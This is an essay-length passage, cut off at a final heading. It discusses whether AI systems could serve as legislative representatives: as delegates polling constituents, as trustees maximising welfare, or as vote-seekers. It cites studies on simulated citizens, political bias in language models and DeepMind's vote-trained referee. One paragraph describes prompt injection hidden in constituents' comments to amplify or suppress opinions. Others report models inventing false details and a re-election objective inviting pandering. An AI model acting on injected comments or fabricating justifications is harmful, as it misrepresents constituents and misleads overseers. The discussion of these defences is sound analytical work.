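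In one test, GPT-6-sol answered eight policy questions for 640 fictional Koreans, and the simulated shares differed from national survey results by 31 percentage points on average. An error matters to a majority rule only if it changes which side has the majority, but by the published figures this happened on three of the eight questions. For instance, 56% of real respondents preferred tax benefits to cash as support for marriage and childbirth, but only 11% of the simulated citizens did. The simulated citizens were also too alike. Given the original questionnaire, two of them with the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of answers nearly half the time, compared with at most 8% of the time for real people matched the same way.

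The researchers also used a real deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a panel, give it balanced information and time for discussion, and survey it again. In 2017 such a panel considered whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume at the start, 59.3% after the information stage and 59.2% after three days of discussion. For each of six models, Jang and colleagues created 498 agents with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of actual respondents. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After a simulated discussion, all six sets of agents had a majority for halting construction, so a delegate that relied on any of these models would have voted against the people it represented.

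The simulated discussion was much shorter than the real one, so the final comparison is somewhat unfair. But four of the six models already had the wrong majority before the discussion began. The agents did better when the researchers told them how their real counterparts had answered the first survey and restated that answer in the debate. Five of the six models then finished with a majority for resuming, mostly because the agents stayed on the side they had been told to take.

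The two studies probably differ because their models had different information. The Brazilian models had learned from thousands of choices by similar people about the same policies, whereas the Korean agents started with little more than personal details. On this evidence, prediction can extend a real survey but cannot replace one. A careful AI delegate would poll a random sample on each important bill, use a model to fill the gaps, and hold back some real answers to measure the model's errors. Citizens could also supply far more information through personal agents, as on the platform *Habermolt* (2026) describes, but that differs from having a single delegate for the whole seat.

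### Ostrogorski's paradox and the mandate

Even a delegate that knows its constituents' opinions perfectly can end up opposing the programme they voted for if it consults them on each bill. Suppose five voters choose between parties X and Y, which disagree on three issues. Each voter cares equally about the issues and supports the party they agree with on more of them.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Vote in the election |
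|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 |

X wins the election by 3 votes to 2, yet on every issue voters prefer Y's position by 3 to 2. Each of X's three supporters disagrees with it on a different issue, and on that issue forms a majority with Y's two supporters, who agree with Y on everything. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a milder form, in which the winning party disagrees with the majority on most issues rather than all of them.

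A party that wins an election usually claims that voters have given it a mandate to carry out its programme. In the example, X could truthfully say that a majority chose it over Y, but it could not infer that a majority wanted anything in its programme. In a paper on American presidential mandates, James Stimson and his co-authors report that political scientists are also sceptical of such claims because elections are too complex for the public to send a single signal. An AI delegate therefore has a good argument for asking constituents about each bill instead of treating its election as an instruction.

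The same table also counts against the delegate. If it follows the majority on every issue, it votes for Y's position three times, and voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two issues out of three. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, use the same pattern of opinions to illustrate Anscombe's paradox, in which a majority would rather have all the majority decisions reversed than keep them all. The delegate could follow the majority on every vote and then lose its seat to a rival who promised to reverse all those decisions.

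So "the majority" is ambiguous even when everyone's opinions are known and fixed. Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, attributes the instability to the level of aggregation, because majority votes on single issues and on whole programmes can give opposite results. The delegate's best reply is that a legislature passes laws one at a time, and that people who dislike the combined result can vote on it at the next election. This reply is reasonable for separate bills but weaker for a budget, where a majority may support each tax cut and each spending increase without supporting the resulting debt.

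Large majorities also rule out Anscombe's paradox. An older theorem, which Baharav and colleagues extend, shows that it cannot occur if the majorities on the issues average at least three-quarters. For the paradox to occur, more people must disagree with most of the package than agree with most of it. Even if everyone else agreed with all of it, average agreement would be below 75%. In the table, each majority is only 60%. The theorem doesn't cover how often the paradox occurs when majorities are smaller, and the table is no evidence that it occurs often, because it was constructed to show that the paradox is possible.

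A different inconsistency appears if every seat has an AI delegate. In an example adapted from Miller, five districts have three voters each. All three voters in two of the districts support a bill, as does one voter in each of the other three. Nine of the fifteen voters are in favour, but the delegates vote it down by 3 to 2. Human politics has the same problem, as in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, when the candidate with fewer votes won. A delegate can answer that this is a fault in how the country draws its districts. It could avoid the problem by following national opinion, but then it would no longer be its constituents' delegate.

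### Uninformed voters, minorities and manipulated polls

Most constituents will not have read the bill, and Burke's complaint that voters decide before they have heard the discussion applies to a poll as much as to binding instructions. The delegate could send the people in its sample a summary with arguments from both sides, or refer difficult bills to a panel of constituents that meets for several days. The Shin-Kori poll is somewhat encouraging, because information and discussion changed the panel's overall support by only about two percentage points. A delegate that had polled the panel on the first day would have cast the same vote. However, the poll covered a single, well-publicised question, and overall support can stay steady while people change their minds in opposite directions.

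On an obscure bill, many respondents may answer more or less at random. In a large sample, random answers roughly cancel out, which leaves the decision to people with a real view. But shared mistakes don't cancel out, so if most constituents believe that a tax raises ten times what it does, the delegate will vote on that belief. Defenders of the delegate model ultimately reply that people are entitled to make mistakes about their own laws, as they are when they choose a government. Whether someone prefers a delegate or a trustee depends largely on whether they accept this argument.

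Minorities have a more serious complaint, since the rule lets 51% of constituents defeat the other 49% on every vote. Miller's analysis partly answers this. If opinions on two issues are unrelated and each majority is as small as possible, only about a quarter of people win both times and about half win once, so people who lose one vote have a good chance of winning another. This does not help a religious or linguistic minority that loses to the same majority on every issue it cares about. It also does not help people with a great deal at stake, because the rule counts a mild preference as much as a strong one, a weakness that is easy to see in a divisive referendum.

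To protect permanent minorities, the delegate needs a limit that rules out certain votes whatever the polls show, such as any vote to remove a listed right. Courts and constitutions already restrain human majorities in this way, and people could inspect a written limit in a machine. But whoever writes the list overrules the majority in advance, so a delegate with a long list starts to resemble a trustee. A short list of rights that the constituents have approved would be easier to defend.

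Finally, people can manipulate a poll. Anyone who organised enough users could sway Gaitana's platform, and Negrin and VanderMey jokingly answer the same worry with a "hacking-proof force field". Random sampling is a better defence because the operator chooses whom to ask. If 500 activists lived in a constituency the size of Great Yarmouth, a random sample of 1,000 electors would include about seven of them on average.

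Predicting constituents' views gives attackers another way to manipulate the delegate. Anyone who can alter the model or its training data can shift the estimates for thousands of people at once, and none of them would know that their views had been misrepresented. If the system also reads constituents' written comments, an attacker can hide instructions to the model in a comment. Gudiño-Rosero studies this type of attack, known as prompt injection, in systems that use language models to find a consensus, and describes how it can amplify some opinions or suppress others. The delegate's best protection is a sample of real answers that an independent body collects and counts without using the model. If the sample and the model's estimate show different majorities, the delegate should vote with the majority in the sample.

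## The case for an AI that judges its constituents' interests

People who prefer a trustee to a delegate argue that voters mostly care about how a law will affect their lives, and that their opinion of a bill is a poor guide to its effects. A tenant may support a rent freeze because she wants to stay in her flat. If the freeze would lead her landlord to sell the flat, a trustee would vote against it to help her stay.

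An AI system has far more time than the tenant to find out what the freeze would do. It could read the whole bill and the research from every country that has tried something similar, which almost no constituent and few MPs will do. This argument works best when people agree on what they want but are mistaken about how to get it. It is weaker when they want different things, because an AI system can't learn from reading whose wishes should come first.

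### Parliament and the death penalty

Human representatives have overruled the majority on serious questions. British MPs suspended hanging for murder in 1965 and abolished it permanently in 1969, although public opinion had not favoured abolition at any time since the Second World War, according to Wright's *Arguing for the Death Penalty* (2010). MPs had free votes on the issue, as they did on assisted dying. Supporters of hanging hoped the polls would win over undecided MPs, but Wright concludes that they overestimated how much public opinion mattered.

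James Callaghan, the Home Secretary, defended this openly. He said Parliament sometimes has to "act in advance of public opinion and give a lead" (Time, 1969). He pointed out that Britain had executed only about two people a year before 1965, too few to make much difference to law and order. The Commons backed him by 343 votes to 185. If AI delegates had held those seats, Britain would probably have kept the death penalty.

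The polls were arguably a poor guide even to what people thought about hanging. Seal, who has studied public attitudes to capital punishment in this period, notes that people often support it in the abstract but have doubts about how it works in practice. She gives the example of Derek Bentley, whom Britain hanged in 1953 for the murder of a policeman, although Bentley was already under arrest when his friend fired the shot. Someone who told a pollster that murderers should hang could still think it was wrong to hang Bentley.

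Critics see the same history as a failure of democracy. McDonagh, writing in The Spectator, complains that MPs were "wildly at odds" with most voters on the issue for half a century. Support for hanging all murderers has mostly declined since the 1960s, according to AMSR, an archive of market and social research. This doesn't prove that MPs were right, because opinion may have followed the law.

The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because few voters cared enough about capital punishment to change their vote. Wright cites a 1959 Gallup poll that ranked it twentieth out of 22 issues that might affect people's choice of party. MPs could therefore follow their own judgment with little risk to their seats, which they could not have done on taxes or pensions.

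### Adding up welfare

Whether abolition served the public's interest depends on what the calculation includes. Suppose that hanging deters nobody, and that there are two executions a year, each of which reduces the condemned person's welfare by 100 points. If 20 million people each feel a thousandth of a point worse off because murderers no longer hang, their loss comes to 20,000 points, and a trustee that adds everything up votes to keep hanging. If the designer leaves out people's feelings about how the law treats others, the trustee votes for abolition on the same facts.

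Economists call a formula of this kind a social welfare function. It gives each option a score for how good it is for society, and the option with the highest score wins. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe two standard versions. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight:

$$W = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$$

where $u_1$ is the welfare of the first person, and so on. The other version, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the person who is worst off:

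$$W = \min(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n)$$

Philosophers have also proposed compromises that count everybody but give extra weight to people who have little. One is to add up the square roots of the scores, so that a ten-point gain counts for more if it goes to someone at 20 than to someone at 70. The table compares the three formulas on two invented bills that affect three groups of equal size.

| | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest score |
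|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 20 | 60 | 70 | 150 | 20.6 | 20 |
| Bill A | 10 | 70 | 75 | 155 | 20.2 | 10 |
| Bill B | 19 | 90 | 100 | 209 | 23.8 | 19 |

A trustee that uses the plain sum votes for both bills, including Bill A, which halves the welfare of the poorest group. A trustee that considers only the worst off votes against both, rejecting large gains for two-thirds of the public to save the remaining third from losing one point. A trustee that sums the square roots votes against Bill A and for Bill B, which is probably what most people would want. Somebody still has to decide how steeply the weight should fall as people become better off.

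All three formulas assume that a score of 60 means the same for one person as for another. Without that assumption, the trustee could use only each person's ranking of the options. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that, under a few mild conditions, no method of combining individual rankings always gives a consistent ranking for society unless one person's ranking decides everything. Comparable scores avoid this problem, but nobody has a way to measure them directly.

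Korinek and Balwit therefore think that an AI system should follow society's preferences only where people broadly agree. If society agrees that option A is better than B and C but can't rank B against C, the system has guidance to choose A but none for choosing between the other two. This rule is reasonable for a company's software, which can often leave the contested choice to its owner. It helps a representative much less, because the bills that divide a parliament are usually the ones on which people don't broadly agree.

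### The constituency and the nation

The trustee also needs to know whose scores to include. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it considers the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, a developer's recommendation system succeeds in keeping people on a social network but also makes politics more polarised. If the developer doesn't mind the polarisation, the system is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

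If the constituency takes the operator's place, an AI trustee that serves only its own constituents could fail in the same way. Suppose a package of local projects covers 326 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. Each project is worth £10 million to the seat that gets it and costs £15 million, shared equally among all 650 seats. Each seat pays about £7.5 million for the whole package, so the 326 seats with a project gain about £2.5 million each. If every seat has a trustee that considers only its own constituents' interests, the package passes by 326 votes to 324, and the country loses £1.63 billion.

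Trustees that counted the whole nation's interests would all reject the package, so the wider objective is clearly better for spending bills. But Korinek and Balwit observe that larger groups agree on less, so a trustee for the nation has fewer settled preferences to follow than a trustee for a small town. And if every trustee pursued the same national total with the same software, there would be little reason to have 650 of them. A mixed objective might give constituents some extra weight, partly because their representative is more likely to know how a bill would affect them.

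### The weight on future years

Besides the rule that adds up six five-year periods, Fulay and colleagues used a simpler one in which the model gives each option a short-term and a long-term score for the voter:

$$U(\alpha) = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}}$$

Suppose a yes vote scores 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a no vote scores 60 and 50. With weight $\alpha$ on the short term and $1-\alpha$ on the long term, the total is $80 - 50\alpha$ for yes and $50 + 10\alpha$ for no, so the trustee votes yes only if $\alpha$ is below 0.5.

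With an $\alpha$ near 1, the six-period rule counts the last five years almost as much as the first, but the simpler rule almost ignores the long term. A designer who wanted a far-sighted trustee and copied $\alpha = 0.9$ from the six-period rule into the simpler one would get a no, by 59 to 35. Anyone who publishes a trustee's weights should therefore publish the formula too.

The six-period rule also stops after 30 years, so it leaves out much of the harm from today's carbon emissions. And both rules score one voter at a time, so the AI still needs a way to turn many results into a single vote. If a bill gives 60 people two points each and takes 30 points from each of 40 others, a trustee that counts how many people gain and how many lose does no better than a delegate. It votes yes, 60 to 40, although the group loses 1,080 points overall.

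### The delegate and trustee experiment

The experiment by Fulay and colleagues used 100 imaginary voters, with biographies written by GPT-4o. There were 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Some of the policies were contested, such as a higher minimum wage, stricter abortion rules and more immigration. Five topics had a fairly stable expert consensus: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The researchers paired each proposal with one that took the opposite stance, to check whether the wording affected the votes.

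The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The researchers worded the delegate's question in five ways and the trustee's in three for each formula. To find a model's default position, they asked it, without mentioning any voter, whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. The table gives the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's default position, with the trustee weighted heavily towards the long term.

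| | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

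The models' default positions on these policies were mostly liberal, so the change from delegate to trustee affected Republicans most. Averaged across the models, support for increasing immigration into the United States rose from 59% to 92%, so a trustee would have strongly favored an increase even if its constituents were evenly divided.

The same change brought votes closer to expert opinion on topics where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and across all five topics, votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles went from agreeing with the experts 68% of the time to 87%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the experts slightly less as a trustee. Someone who trusts the experts on vaccines and climate would see these results as the best evidence for an AI trustee.

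### Why expert agreement and political bias arrive together

In one published example, Margaret Thompson is an invented Republican in poor health who helps support her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. Acting as her trustee, however, it favored the pension because it would ease her money worries. It scored a yes vote at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and a no vote at 50 and 40. Yes scores higher over both periods, so no value of $\alpha$ can change the vote.

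Margaret's belief in self-reliance affected her delegate's vote but had no visible effect on her trustee's scores. Under its prompts, the trustee scored how well off she would be, counting things such as money, relationships and career, and a law can offend her principles without making her worse off in any of those ways. The scores therefore depend on the model's own view of what the policy would do. That view is based on good evidence in the case of vaccines, but its view of pensions comes partly from whatever made its default position liberal.

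The experiment cannot show whether the trustees followed expertise or their own defaults, because 39 of the models' 40 default answers on the consensus topics in the published table matched the experts' views. A better test would use questions on which a model's default position conflicts with the evidence. If the trustee still sided with the experts, that would show that estimating people's welfare makes it reason better.

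A defender of the trustee could also argue that the shift on contested policies is partly correct. Perhaps a universal pension would make Margaret and many people on low incomes better off, and party loyalty keeps them from voting for it. The study doesn't measure anyone's welfare, so it cannot rule this out. But Margaret might well reply that she fully understood how the pension would affect her finances and still thought it was wrong.

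A different definition of interest would leave room for that reply. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. A trustee built on this idea would estimate how Margaret would vote if she had all its information about the pension, and she might still believe in self-reliance. This estimate seems closer than a welfare score to what people want from a good representative. It is also harder to check, because nobody can observe how a perfectly informed Margaret would vote.

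Some of the scores were too unstable to represent voters' interests under any definition. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters, and to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. It also voted both to ban genetically modified food and to allow it, and Claude Haiku made a similar mistake. These contradictions came to light only because the researchers had asked each question both ways. They suspect that GPT-4o mini was not capable enough to produce reliable scores.

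### Newer models and real decisions

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with current models, or asked real voters whether they would accept a trustee voting on their behalf. *Habermolt* involved real people, but its agents start from their users' views, which makes them closer to delegates. But researchers have measured the default positions of newer models, which matter because a trustee relies on them heavily.

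Most models still lean left when asked questions directly. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people judged models' answers to 200 political prompts from Reddit users. Every model except Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, won more approval on average from liberals than from conservatives, although the lean varied by issue. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged about −8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

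Telling a trustee to be neutral may not remove its political lean. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models gave much the same answers when told to be centrist as when told nothing, yet their answers to individual propositions placed them on the libertarian left. A model can also balance an essay more easily than a vote. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues from the Swedish election, and GPT's text was mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of them.

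The lean may also shrink when a model is asked about an actual law. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a 75-question survey that Swiss election candidates complete, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models agreed most with the left. He then asked leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about 48 real referendums, using summaries from the official booklets that voters receive. These models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right.

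Two of the eight models that gave usable answers had a different bias, towards voting no. Grok voted yes in only three of the 48 referendums and Mistral in eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A trustee like that would oppose most changes in the law. Llama 4 Maverick's votes also varied with the language used, from 54% yes in French to 94% in Italian, whereas GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the questions.

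GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 47 of the 48 referendums. If it did so by judgment, a trustee would seldom have to overrule Swiss voters, but the model may have remembered the results. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, although there were few of those to test. He also asked the models how they would vote and didn't ask them to estimate anyone's welfare, so his results show that the lean depends on the type of question but don't show that a trustee would be free of it.

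An AI representative's ignorance may be a bigger danger than its ideology. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models the content of 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write the official explanation for each. Another model scored the results against the real explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6, and three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

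The models did best on bills with a familiar pattern, such as those that put European Union directives into Romanian law. They did worst on bills with particular local causes, such as one that set aside money for a religious institution, and made up plausible reasons for these bills. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right kinds of argument but supported them with false details, including invented article numbers. Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main risk to legislators is a model that doesn't know the context.

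The sample is small, and the scores partly reflect length, since the judging model tended to favour longer answers. An official explanation also gives only the reasons a bill's sponsors chose to state. Still, the pattern counts against a constituency trustee, whose advantage over a national one should be local knowledge. A model's training data probably contains a great deal about carbon taxes and very little about the harbour in Great Yarmouth, but the model can produce a confident score for either.

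### The charge of paternalism

The oldest objection to a trustee is that adults are entitled to decide what is good for them. Korinek and Balwit make a version of this objection using the example of a perfect altruist who operates an AI system for society's benefit. They argue that if he misreads what society wants, or society changes its mind, he becomes a dictator unless some democratic process can correct him. An AI trustee would be in the same position, and the company that trains it could influence many votes.

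The trustee's defenders can reply that human representatives already make these judgments and hide their weights, whereas a machine can publish them. For each bill, it could also publish the weight at which its vote would change. In the earlier example, constituents would learn that their representative voted yes but would have voted no if the short-term weight had been above 0.5. No MP gives voters such exact information. But published weights would not have revealed the problem with Margaret's pension, because that vote depended entirely on the estimates.

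Audits could check the trustee's estimates. An auditor could reverse the wording of a bill, as Fulay and colleagues did, or translate it, as Barmettler did, and see whether the vote changes. A sharper test for political bias would change only the party in a voter's biography. The trustee's estimate of what a pension is worth to that person should hardly change, since their income, health and family would be the same. Korinek and Balwit also suggest impact assessments for AI systems, like those governments require before building a motorway. A legislature could require one before a trustee takes a seat.

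Auditors who compare several models could miss mistakes that the models share. On the Swiss survey, the leading models agreed with one another more than politicians in the same party did. If every model makes the same mistake about immigration, their agreement will make the mistake look better founded. The auditors would need evidence from outside the models, such as forecasts by human experts and records of what happened after similar laws passed.

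The trustee could also be required to explain itself whenever it departs from majority opinion. It would still need the delegate's polls to estimate that opinion. It would then state, for example, that 62% of constituents opposed the bill, and name the effects that outweighed their view. Callaghan did much the same when he told the Commons why it should not wait for the public. The Romanian results are a warning that a model can write a convincing explanation with false details. The explanation should therefore include the scores that produced the vote and the evidence for each, so that a journalist or a rival candidate can dispute them.

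These replies would let constituents see what the trustee is doing, but not change it. The best answer to the charge of paternalism is probably to let constituents set the weights. Once each parliament, they could vote on how much the long term should count, how much priority the worst off should have, and whether to put the constituency or the nation first. The trustee would then judge only a bill's likely effects. Margaret could still lose an argument about what the pension would do for her, but if she and her neighbours wanted self-reliance to count, they could add it to the score.

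## The case for an AI that has to win re-election

Constituents who set a trustee's weights have to put numbers on things they have never measured, such as how much self-reliance is worth compared with a larger pension. Few people could do this with any confidence, but most can say whether they want to keep their representative. A vote-seeking objective relies on this easier judgment. It rewards an AI representative for its vote share or its chance of re-election. In the second version, the system picks the option $a$ on each bill that has the highest value of

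$$\Pr(\text{re-election} \mid a)$$

and voters decide for themselves what counts as a good record.

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) makes a version of this argument for AI research in general. AI researchers may be biased or unlike the wider public, and if they train a system to win votes, they don't have to choose its goal themselves. The argument seems stronger for a legislature, where a mistake in the goal would become law. If nobody can specify the public interest, the votes of the people who live under the laws may be the best measure of it.

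Voters judge a vote-seeker after a law has taken effect, whereas a delegate asks for their opinion of the bill beforehand. A tenant who supports a rent freeze may turn against her representative if the freeze leads her landlord to sell the flat. A vote-seeker that expects this would vote against the freeze, as a trustee would, without anyone having to define her interests. But this only works if she connects the sale with the freeze before the next election.

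### Discipline and selection

In economic models, elections discipline incumbents who want to stay in office and select better politicians. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, trace the work on voters' power to replace incumbents to Robert Barro (1973) and John Ferejohn (1986), and credit James Fearon (1999) and Timothy Besley with the work on selection. Mansbridge's sanctions and selection models make the same distinction, but the economic models also show when elections do each.

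In a simple discipline model, all politicians are alike. A term in office is worth 1 to the incumbent, and life out of office is worth nothing. The voter sets a standard, such as shorter hospital waits, and re-elects an incumbent who meets it. Meeting it takes effort that costs the incumbent $c$, so a hard-working term is worth $1-c$. The incumbent values each future term less than the one before it, by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. An incumbent who always meets the standard stays in office and gets

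$$(1-c) + \delta(1-c) + \delta^2(1-c) + \dots = \frac{1-c}{1-\delta}$$

An incumbent who ignores the standard gets 1 for the current term and then loses office. Meeting the standard pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

$$c \le \delta$$

If $\delta$ is 0.8, the incumbent will meet a standard that lowers its payoff by 0.5 per term, because steady work is worth 2.5 and shirking is worth 1. It will not meet a standard that lowers its payoff by 0.9 per term, because steady work is then worth only 0.5. The voter should therefore set the highest standard that lowers the incumbent's payoff by no more than 0.8 per term. If the voter demands more, the incumbent shirks for one term and the voter gets nothing.

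Real voters see results more clearly than effort, and results depend partly on luck. Suppose that effort produces good results with probability $p$ and shirking produces them with probability $q$, and that voters re-elect only after good results. The condition becomes

$$c \le \frac{\delta(p-q)}{1-\delta q}$$

With $\delta$ at 0.8, $p$ at 0.8 and $q$ at 0.4, the most demanding standard that voters can enforce falls from 0.8 to about 0.47. Incumbents have less reason to work hard when they may lose despite the effort and may win without it.

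One weakness of the discipline model is that if all politicians are alike, a voter gains nothing by carrying out the threat to remove the incumbent, since the replacement will behave the same way. In selection models, some politicians are better than others, so the voter has a reason to carry it out. Suppose one in five always works hard and the rest always shirk, with the same probabilities of good results as before. After one good term, the chance that the incumbent is a hard worker rises from 20% to 33%, and after two it reaches 50%. After a single bad term it drops to about 8%, so the voter does better with a newcomer, whose chance is 20%.

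Kartik and colleagues model elections that both discipline politicians and select good ones. Their politicians are either good types, who always work, or opportunists, who value office but dislike effort. Voters care only about the current term. If opportunists dislike effort only mildly, results are a clear sign of effort, and politicians are patient, even opportunists may work hard in every term. But the same conditions allow a worse outcome, in which voters sometimes remove incumbents with good reputations because they expect them to slacken, and opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. When incentives are too weak to keep opportunists working all the time, voters eventually remove every opportunist who takes office and settle permanently on a good politician, though the theorem doesn't show that this happens quickly.

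### What carries over to a machine

The threat of defeat cannot discipline an AI system whose objective gives no weight to re-election. Much of the shirking that this threat deters may not arise anyway, since software can easily read a 200-page bill. But in these models of elections, shirking also represents corruption and wasteful projects that benefit special interests. An AI system could engage in both if the people who maintain it wanted it to.

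A designer who adds re-election to the objective also chooses $\delta$, which in a human depends on factors such as age and ambition. A system with $\delta$ set at 0.99 would meet almost any standard that voters could reliably observe. It also need never have a final term, so it can always have another election to win, unlike a human who plans to retire. However, a system that gains from staying in office will do whatever wins votes, including pandering.

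Votes could also shape a system that doesn't have re-election as a goal. Its developer could adjust it after each election to make vote-winning behaviour more likely, much as developers already reward language models for answers that people prefer. But general elections are years apart and provide far too little data for this, so the developer would also need simulated voters.

Selection carries over much better, because it works on any systems that differ from one another and behave consistently. It might even work faster than with humans. If the same system held 100 seats, voters would have 100 results to judge after a single term. In the example above, they could easily tell a hard-working system, with about 80 good results, from a shirking one, with about 40. In practice the results would be less informative than 100 separate trials, because the seats would share one national economy.

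Updates are a bigger obstacle to selection. If the developer replaces the underlying model between elections, the good record belongs to a system that is no longer on the ballot. An electoral authority could require the developer to freeze the system for a full term, but this would also preserve its faults. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that accountability needs "a persona from whom one knows what to expect". A frozen system could arguably meet this condition better than most politicians. The paper also says that elected officials are moral agents to whom their principles mean something, and no electoral rule can give a machine that quality.

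Elections can still discipline the people behind the system. A party that loses seats because of its AI has a strong reason to change it, and so does a company that loses the contract. The pressure is weaker when they have less to lose. For example, a company that supplies the same model to both main parties gets paid whoever wins. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that human politicians often represent their voters badly, and predicts that AI agents could follow their principals more faithfully. An elected system's faithfulness would help voters only if the developer treated them as the principal.

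### A system trained to win votes

The best evidence for a vote-seeking objective comes from an online investment game that Koster and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, ran with people playing for real money. In each of ten rounds, one of four players received ten coins and the other three received between two and ten each, depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put them in a common fund, which grew by 60%. A referee then divided the fund among them. If the referee always divided it equally, a player got back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin put in, so contributions declined over time.

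The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played. They then trained an AI referee on games with these simulated players, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The referee was rewarded for the votes its scheme won from the simulated players against a rival scheme. The researchers then tested the AI's scheme on people, who played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival, in varying order. The participants voted for the scheme they wanted to play under again.

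| Rival scheme | How the rival divides the fund | Votes for the AI's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their own coins that players put in | 54.5% |
| "Rational" AI | As learned from simulated players who maximise their own return | 57.2% |
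| Human referees | As each referee chooses | 62.4% |

The study's three main experiments had 4,776 participants, and another 244 people played in the comparison with human referees. The 61 human referees had played the game before and had trained for up to an hour. They earned £2 for each vote, so they had the same goal as the AI. They lost to the AI partly because they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing generously from a small endowment.

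The winning scheme rewarded players mainly for the share of their coins they contributed, which favoured poorer players, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. No researcher had specified this combination, so the result supports the central claim of the vote-seeking position, that votes can lead a system to a popular policy nobody wrote down.

The "rational" AI was also trained to win votes, but with a poor model of human behaviour. In unequal groups it paid mostly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and most people voted for the other scheme. An AI that seeks votes but misjudges how people will react to a policy can therefore lose even the voters the policy was meant to win over.

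The game suited a vote-seeking objective unusually well. Players saw their payouts after every round, so they knew whether a policy had worked. They tried both schemes under the same conditions and voted straight afterwards. British voters live under one government at a time, so they never see what the other party would have done, and they must judge schools, taxes and wars with a single vote. In the discipline model's terms, $p$ and $q$ were far apart in the game but are much closer together in a general election.

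The game also made majority rule look fairer than it often is, because the poorer players were always in the majority when coins were unequal. In the study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the strongest predictor of a player's vote was whether they expected to do better personally under a scheme. Self-interested voting helped the poor in this game, but it would hurt them in a country where they are a minority. The researchers acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protection for minorities to the system's objective, which would mean writing down part of the public interest after all.

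The AI's overall lead did not hold in the two most unequal versions of the game, where it won 47.4% of votes against the liberal egalitarian scheme, a result statistically no different from a tie.

Researchers also made choices that affected the result, including who took part, which rivals the AI faced and how to count the votes. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the same researchers, describes a method that removes one of these choices. Researchers started with a random scheme and asked people to vote between two games played under it. They then trained a new scheme on those votes and repeated the process. After about seven cycles, the new scheme was more popular than strong human-designed schemes.

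The review also notes that people who know their behaviour will train the system may act strategically to influence it, which would be a serious problem in politics. A lobby could reward or punish an AI representative at one election to change how it votes after the next, as lobbies already do with human politicians. Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government", and would have elected humans decide whether to adopt a policy.

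### Elections among language models

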